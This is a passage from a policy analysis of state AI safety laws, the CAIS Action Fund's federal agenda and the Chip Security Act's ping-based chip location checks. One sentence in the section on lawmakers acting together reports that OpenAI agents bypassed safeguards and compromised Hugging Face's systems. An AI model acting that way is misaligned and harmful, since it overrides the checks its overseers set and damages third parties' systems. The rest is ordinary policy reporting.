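New York's law is good evidence of SB 1047's influence because its first version closely resembled the vetoed bill. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* lists safety protocols before release, incident reports within 72 hours, and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Those sums match SB 1047's maximum penalties for a $100 million training run. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide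 AI Safety Pact* credits New York with building on SB 53, but that description fits the amended law better than the original, which had passed both houses before Newsom signed SB 53.

New York dropped its audit requirement after months of negotiation and heavy industry pressure, according to the NYU centre. Illinois, however, put audits into law. Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI* named OpenAI and Anthropic among the bill's supporters, although OpenAI had opposed SB 1047.

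The lawmakers behind the three laws have also begun to act together. In 2026, they called on the leading AI companies to agree on a slower, independently verified pace of development, after reports that OpenAI agents had bypassed safeguards and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Calvin was right that the campaign would outlast the veto and spread beyond California. But it has mostly spread disclosure requirements, not SB 1047's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk.

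### The Action Fund's record on state laws and preemption

The Action Fund did not sponsor SB 53. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, lists Encode AI (formerly Encode Justice), Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project as the sponsors. The first two had sponsored SB 1047 alongside the Action Fund. On the day of the veto, Calvin said his organisation remained committed to "advocating fiercely for AI safety in California".

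No known public statement by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) Action Fund addresses SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois law. The four policy priorities on its website are chip manufacturing, the security of computing power, malicious use of AI and global cooperation, and none mentions state law. Its position cannot be inferred from this silence, because it may have worked on the later bills in private and its news page omits even SB 1047. The CAIS newsletter described SB 53 without endorsing it.

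The same gap exists on preemption, where federal law overrides state law. Preemption could undo all three laws. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz tried to attach a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local AI laws to a federal budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Encode AI opposed the moratorium in a statement collected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*.

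The White House then issued an executive order to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. By June 2026 the Commerce Department still had not published the list of "onerous" state laws that the order required, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) complained.

That month Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* reported that it would require large developers to plan for severe cybersecurity harms and let auditors check that they followed their plans. It would also override some existing state laws. Encode joined a petition drive against that provision, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*.

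The Action Fund also has no known statement on the moratorium, the executive order or the draft bill. Its position on them cannot be inferred from its preference for federal work, since a group can want strong federal rules and still want states to be free to go further.

### Whether regulation drove AI out of California

The opponents' forecast has had a much weaker test. CalChamber's president, Jennifer Barrera, said in a statement welcoming the veto that SB 1047 would have put California's place as the global hub of innovation "at tremendous risk". The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, said the bill could undermine the competitiveness behind the state's lead. The sponsors' joint release gives a rough baseline for that lead, with 32 of Forbes' top 50 AI companies in California in 2024.

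SB 53 has been in effect since January 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic are still based in San Francisco. This is some evidence against the broad claim that any state AI safety law would make leading developers leave. It is much weaker evidence about SB 1047, because SB 53 lacks most of what opponents objected to in that bill. SB 53 creates no new liability for harm caused by AI, does not ban risky releases and requires no independent audit. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that it also does not require developers to be able to shut a model down. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, so it was unlikely to leave because of it.

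The period is also short, and a company can't move its researchers and offices in a few months. A count of departures would leave out start-ups that chose another state from the beginning. Rapid growth in AI could hide a modest loss, since California could gain companies while its share of the industry fell. A proper test would compare where new AI companies were founded, and where existing ones hired, before and after the law.

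The argument that companies would relocate always had a weakness, because SB 1047 defined a developer by the model it trained and did not mention where the company was based. New York's law applies to developers that make their models available in the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A company that left California but kept selling there would have had little reason to expect to escape regulation. The opponents' concern about open models does not depend on relocation, because a developer could stay in San Francisco and publish fewer of them. SB 53 barely tests that concern, since it doesn't forbid a developer to publish a model that fails a safety test.

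## The national security programme and the Chip Security Act

The Action Fund set out its federal programme in March 2025, less than six months after the veto of SB 1047. The Trump administration had asked for suggestions for its AI Action Plan, and the Action Fund based its reply on *Superintelligence Strategy*, a new paper by Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper treats advanced AI much as Cold War strategists treated nuclear weapons. Its best-known idea is "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which any state that tries to seize a decisive lead in AI must expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

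### Three aims and the safety measures among them

CAIS Action Fund took its three aims from the paper. The first, nonproliferation, meant keeping AI chips away from rogue actors through export controls, a licensing and notification system, and mandatory location verification. The Action Fund also raised the possibility of redirecting the AI Safety Institute, the federal body that tested AI models, to export enforcement.

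Under the second aim, deterrence, the Action Fund called for better intelligence on foreign AI projects and for offensive cyber capabilities to discourage rivals from pursuing dangerous ones. Its summary of the submission describes deterrence only by the United States and its allies, whereas in the paper every state, including the United States, faces the threat of sabotage. The third aim, competitiveness, covered domestic chip production, easier immigration for AI talent, and secure supplies of drones and robots.

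One measure in the submission, listed under deterrence, resembles SB 1047. It would strengthen reporting requirements for frontier developers so that the government could anticipate new capabilities and risks. *Action Fund Policy Priorities* adds whistleblower protection, "know-your-customer" reporting by companies that provide advanced models, and unspecified "safeguards" against national security risks. Neither document includes SB 1047's central duties on testing and release.

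Critics can fairly object that the programme serves rivalry with China more than safety. Most of it would strengthen the United States without making any American model safer, and moving the AI Safety Institute to export enforcement could leave fewer people testing models. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* has a section headed "AI Chips Decide the AI Race" and does not mention accidents or loss of control. If a race pushes developers to cut corners, as many safety researchers fear, urging the country to win it could increase the danger.

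The case for the programme is that chips are the one ingredient of advanced AI that governments can count. A government can't enforce domestic or treaty limits on how chips are used if it doesn't know where they are. Some people who want AI development to stop support the bill for this reason. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, promotes a march against AI extinction and wants the government to keep records of exported chips because the records could later help verify a treaty. A larger American lead might also give American developers more time for safety work, but only if they chose to use it that way.

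Chip tracking could serve safety in future, but the Chip Security Act is not a substitute for SB 1047 because it places no duties on developers regarding the models they train.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

On 8 May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025). Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version a week later. The Senate bill covers advanced chips, and computers containing them, in four export control categories. The Commerce Department would have to ensure that each product had a location verification mechanism before export. Export licence holders would have to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with.

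The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version of the bill on 26 March 2026, according to its announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The vote was 42–0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The new text gives Commerce several ways to check on chips, including on-site audits, company certifications and ping-based location verification, which estimates a chip's distance by timing a signal. Rehman, who has no legal training but quotes the text at length, noted that most of the deadlines were also longer.

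| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House committee text, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic requirement | A mechanism that verifies location | A mechanism that verifies whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern" |
| Deadline for that requirement | 180 days | One year |
| Deadline for reporting rules | 180 days | One year |
| Study of further mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
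| Action after the study | Commerce must require the mechanisms it finds appropriate within two years | Commerce may require them within two years |
| Government record of chip locations | Optional | Optional |

The added options address one of industry's practical objections. Some data centres are "air-gapped", meaning cut off from outside networks for security, so their chips could not respond to a ping. An inspector could count the chips instead.

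The committee text calls for "periodic" audits, and Rehman pointed out that a company expecting an inspector can move incriminating equipment beforehand. A count can still show that chips may be missing, but not where they went. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites reporting on Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's own count of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000.

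### The arithmetic of a ping

In ping-based verification, a server at a known location sends the chip a challenge. The chip returns a cryptographic signature that only it can produce, and the server times the round trip. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, as saying that the timing lets officials "rule out that the chip is further away" than it should be. The method establishes the chip's maximum distance from the server but not its exact location.

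A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond (ms). Because it has to travel both ways:

maximum distance = 200 km/ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

A round trip of 0.8 ms leaves at most 0.4 ms for each direction, so the chip is no more than 80 km, or 50 miles, from the server. This matches the figure the Action Fund uses. However, the calculation assumes fibre. Radio signals travel at about 300 km per ms, so if a smuggler could have used a radio link, a cautious inspector would have to allow for a distance of up to 120 km.

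Delay makes the estimate less precise. If indirect cables and busy equipment add 2 ms, the round trip takes 2.8 ms and the maximum distance grows to 280 km. An honest owner can therefore fail the check. A smuggler gains nothing by adding delay, because it only makes the chip look further away.

Relaying does not help the smuggler much either. Suppose a chip licensed for Kuala Lumpur is in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, and the smuggler puts a relay computer beside the server in Kuala Lumpur. The relay cannot sign the challenge itself. If it forwards the challenge to Shenzhen, the signal takes at least 25 ms to get there and back through fibre, and that delay reveals that the chip is not in Kuala Lumpur.

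The check doesn't always need 50-mile precision. A 10 ms round trip from Kuala Lumpur puts a chip within 1,000 km of the city, which is enough to rule out China. Hanoi is harder because it is about 150 km from the Chinese border. A 2 ms round trip there would leave part of China within range.

This arithmetic answers some criticisms of location checks. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports the objection that smugglers could fool the checks with proxies or artificial delays. Those tricks work against systems that rely on an internet address, and added delay can distort estimates of an exact position, but neither can make a distant chip pass a strict distance limit.

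Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could also have a nearby computer respond in its place. Chips that are switched off or offline do not respond, and CSIS notes that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a missing response is poor evidence of smuggling. A chip may also be in Singapore, as its licence requires, while a Chinese company rents it over the internet. The Chip Security Act covers the movement of chips and leaves remote access to other rules.

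### The estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips

In all three of its pieces on the bill, the Action Fund says that smugglers moved an estimated 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5–7 billion, to China in 2024. The 140,000 figure is the median estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS gave a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, which the Action Fund never mentions, and warned readers not to treat its estimate as a sum of confirmed cases.

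The researchers extrapolated from known smuggling cases, using a model of how smugglers buy and re-export chips. They estimated that smuggled chips supplied between 1 and 40 per cent of the computing power China acquired for training AI in 2024, with a median of about 10 per cent.

Later work supports the middle of the estimate. Epoch AI, a research group, put the 2024 total at about 169,000 chips, with a 90 per cent range of 66,000 to 440,000. It gave the equivalent range for the CNAS estimate as 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI used newer indictments but borrowed part of the CNAS method, so the two studies aren't fully independent. By the end of 2025, public allegations alone covered chips with the computing power of almost 300,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, although most of the allegations were still unproven in court.

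The Action Fund's figure is therefore a reasonable central estimate, but it omits the uncertainty. The Action Fund uses the figure less carefully. In its March 2026 endorsement, it said the diverted chips were "powering everything from PLA missile simulations to Uyghur surveillance systems" (the PLA is China's military). The missile case in its earlier explainer involved a US company's chip software, not smuggled AI chips. In the explainer, the Action Fund does say that advanced AI chips have powered systems that track Uyghurs, but it does not link those chips to the 2024 smuggling.

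### "Proven technology" and Nvidia's admission

The endorsement also called location verification "a proven technology that can deploy at scale". The chip industry's trade group took the opposite view, calling the bill's mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" (DQIndia, *Semiconductor Industry Association statement on Chip Security Act*).

When the Action Fund first argued for the bill, it had better evidence that verification was feasible than that it was proven. Researchers had shown ping-based verification working on Nvidia's H100 chips, and Nvidia had said that a software version was "technically feasible to develop", which implies that it still had to be developed. In its December 2025 fact sheet, *The Chip Security Act*, the Action Fund complained of a "Catch-22" in which industry opposed deployment and then cited the lack of deployment as a reason for doubt. That is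 a fair criticism of the demand for proof "at a global deployment scale", but it doesn't show that the technology was proven beyond a prototype.

Cost was never much of an obstacle. Transformer reported an estimate by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that the method would need 100 to 500 servers around the world at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5–12.5 million a year. The software update might cost less than $1 million. CSIS cites the same sums but also mentions the cost of audits, staff and compliance systems, which is harder to estimate.

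The industry's position weakened in November 2026. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately accepted that the company could do what the bill required. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes him describing their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster said that Nvidia never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

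Nvidia's own actions soon made his account more believable. On 30 November the company said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location from server data and signal delays. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) adds that Nvidia gave no start date, and that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best.

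The Action Fund was right that the technology was feasible, and the trade group's description of it as "potentially infeasible" now looks wrong. Calling it "proven" still goes too far, because Fleet Intelligence shows only that location checks can run on a large number of chips whose owners cooperate. Under the bill, the checks would have to catch owners who are trying to cheat.

### Backdoors, kill switches and geofencing

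Security critics worry more about the mechanism's side effects than about whether it would work. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argued that attackers who found a flaw in the mechanism could learn where sensitive government and military chips were, or even disable them. It compared the bill to the Clipper chip, an encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read messages. In 1994 an AT&T researcher found a major flaw in that feature.

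The Action Fund replied that ping-based verification needs only a software update, uses existing secure channels and cannot read a chip's data. This addresses most of the Clipper comparison, because the Clipper chip was meant to expose private messages, while a ping exposes only an approximate distance. The update could still introduce bugs, as any new networked software can.

The fact sheet's claim that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware goes further than its evidence supports. It quotes a clause saying that nobody may read the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing here means making a chip stop working outside approved places. Saying that a law does not require something is weaker than banning it, and the quoted words do not mention backdoors or spyware.

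The Senate bill as introduced has no such clause, so the fact sheet's quotation came from a different version. The Senate text even orders a study of "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, after which Commerce could require any method it found appropriate. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy had good reason to see this as a possible route to a kill switch, but its claim that manufacturers would "in effect" be installing one went further than the text supports.

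Critics, including chip buyers who fear that tracking will lead to remote control, can also cite the Action Fund's own priorities. The Action Fund supports "hardware-level geofencing" on its priorities page, to make chips unusable in unauthorised countries. Yet it says in its fact sheet that it doesn't want kill switches or backdoors either, and it cites the absence of a geofencing requirement in the bill's favour. It has not publicly explained the difference. It may have changed its mind, since the priorities page is undated, or it may see location checks as a first step.

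The fact sheet also offers an assurance about government surveillance, saying that companies would keep the location data unless they found evidence of diversion or tampering. But both versions of the bill would let Commerce keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, and the Senate text would let the department demand this information from exporters. The Action Fund openly supports a chip registry on its priorities page.

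### Exports and foreign trust

The Action Fund also argues that verification would increase legitimate exports by letting officials allow more sales to trusted buyers. Without it, officials must either restrict sales to countries where smuggling is common or accept that some chips will reach China. The Senate bill supports this idea by requiring yearly recommendations from Commerce on loosening controls for chips with approved mechanisms, but it would not require the department to loosen them.

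CSIS warned that tracking could instead push foreign customers towards suppliers they see as more neutral. It pointed to July 2025, when Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied installing. This shows that suspicion can spread even without a tracking law, but China's reaction is weak evidence of how customers in Malaysia or France would react. Nvidia's decision to impose tracking on foreign cloud companies suggests that it now considers the commercial risk acceptable. How those companies respond will be better evidence than either side has had so far.

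### The bill in the annual defence package

Supporters have tried to pass the Chip Security Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that by July 2026 lawmakers were moving to add it and two other export control measures to the bill. The others are the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of chip-making equipment.

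Events unrelated to the Action Fund helped the bill. In November, Reuters reported that spying allegations involving Nvidia were likely to speed up the legislation (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, supported the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, described Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed to join the package. At a Senate hearing the same day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. In 2025 he had said there was "no evidence" of diversion.

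As of 5 December 2026 the Chip Security Act was not law. Congressional leaders had not released the final defence text, both chambers still had to vote on it, and the president had to sign it. The Act's inclusion in that text was likely but not certain, since Nvidia had helped to get a similar chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from the previous year's package. The final text would determine whether the protection against kill switches remained and how long Commerce had to act. Under the committee's one-year deadline, the first compulsory checks might not begin before December 2027.
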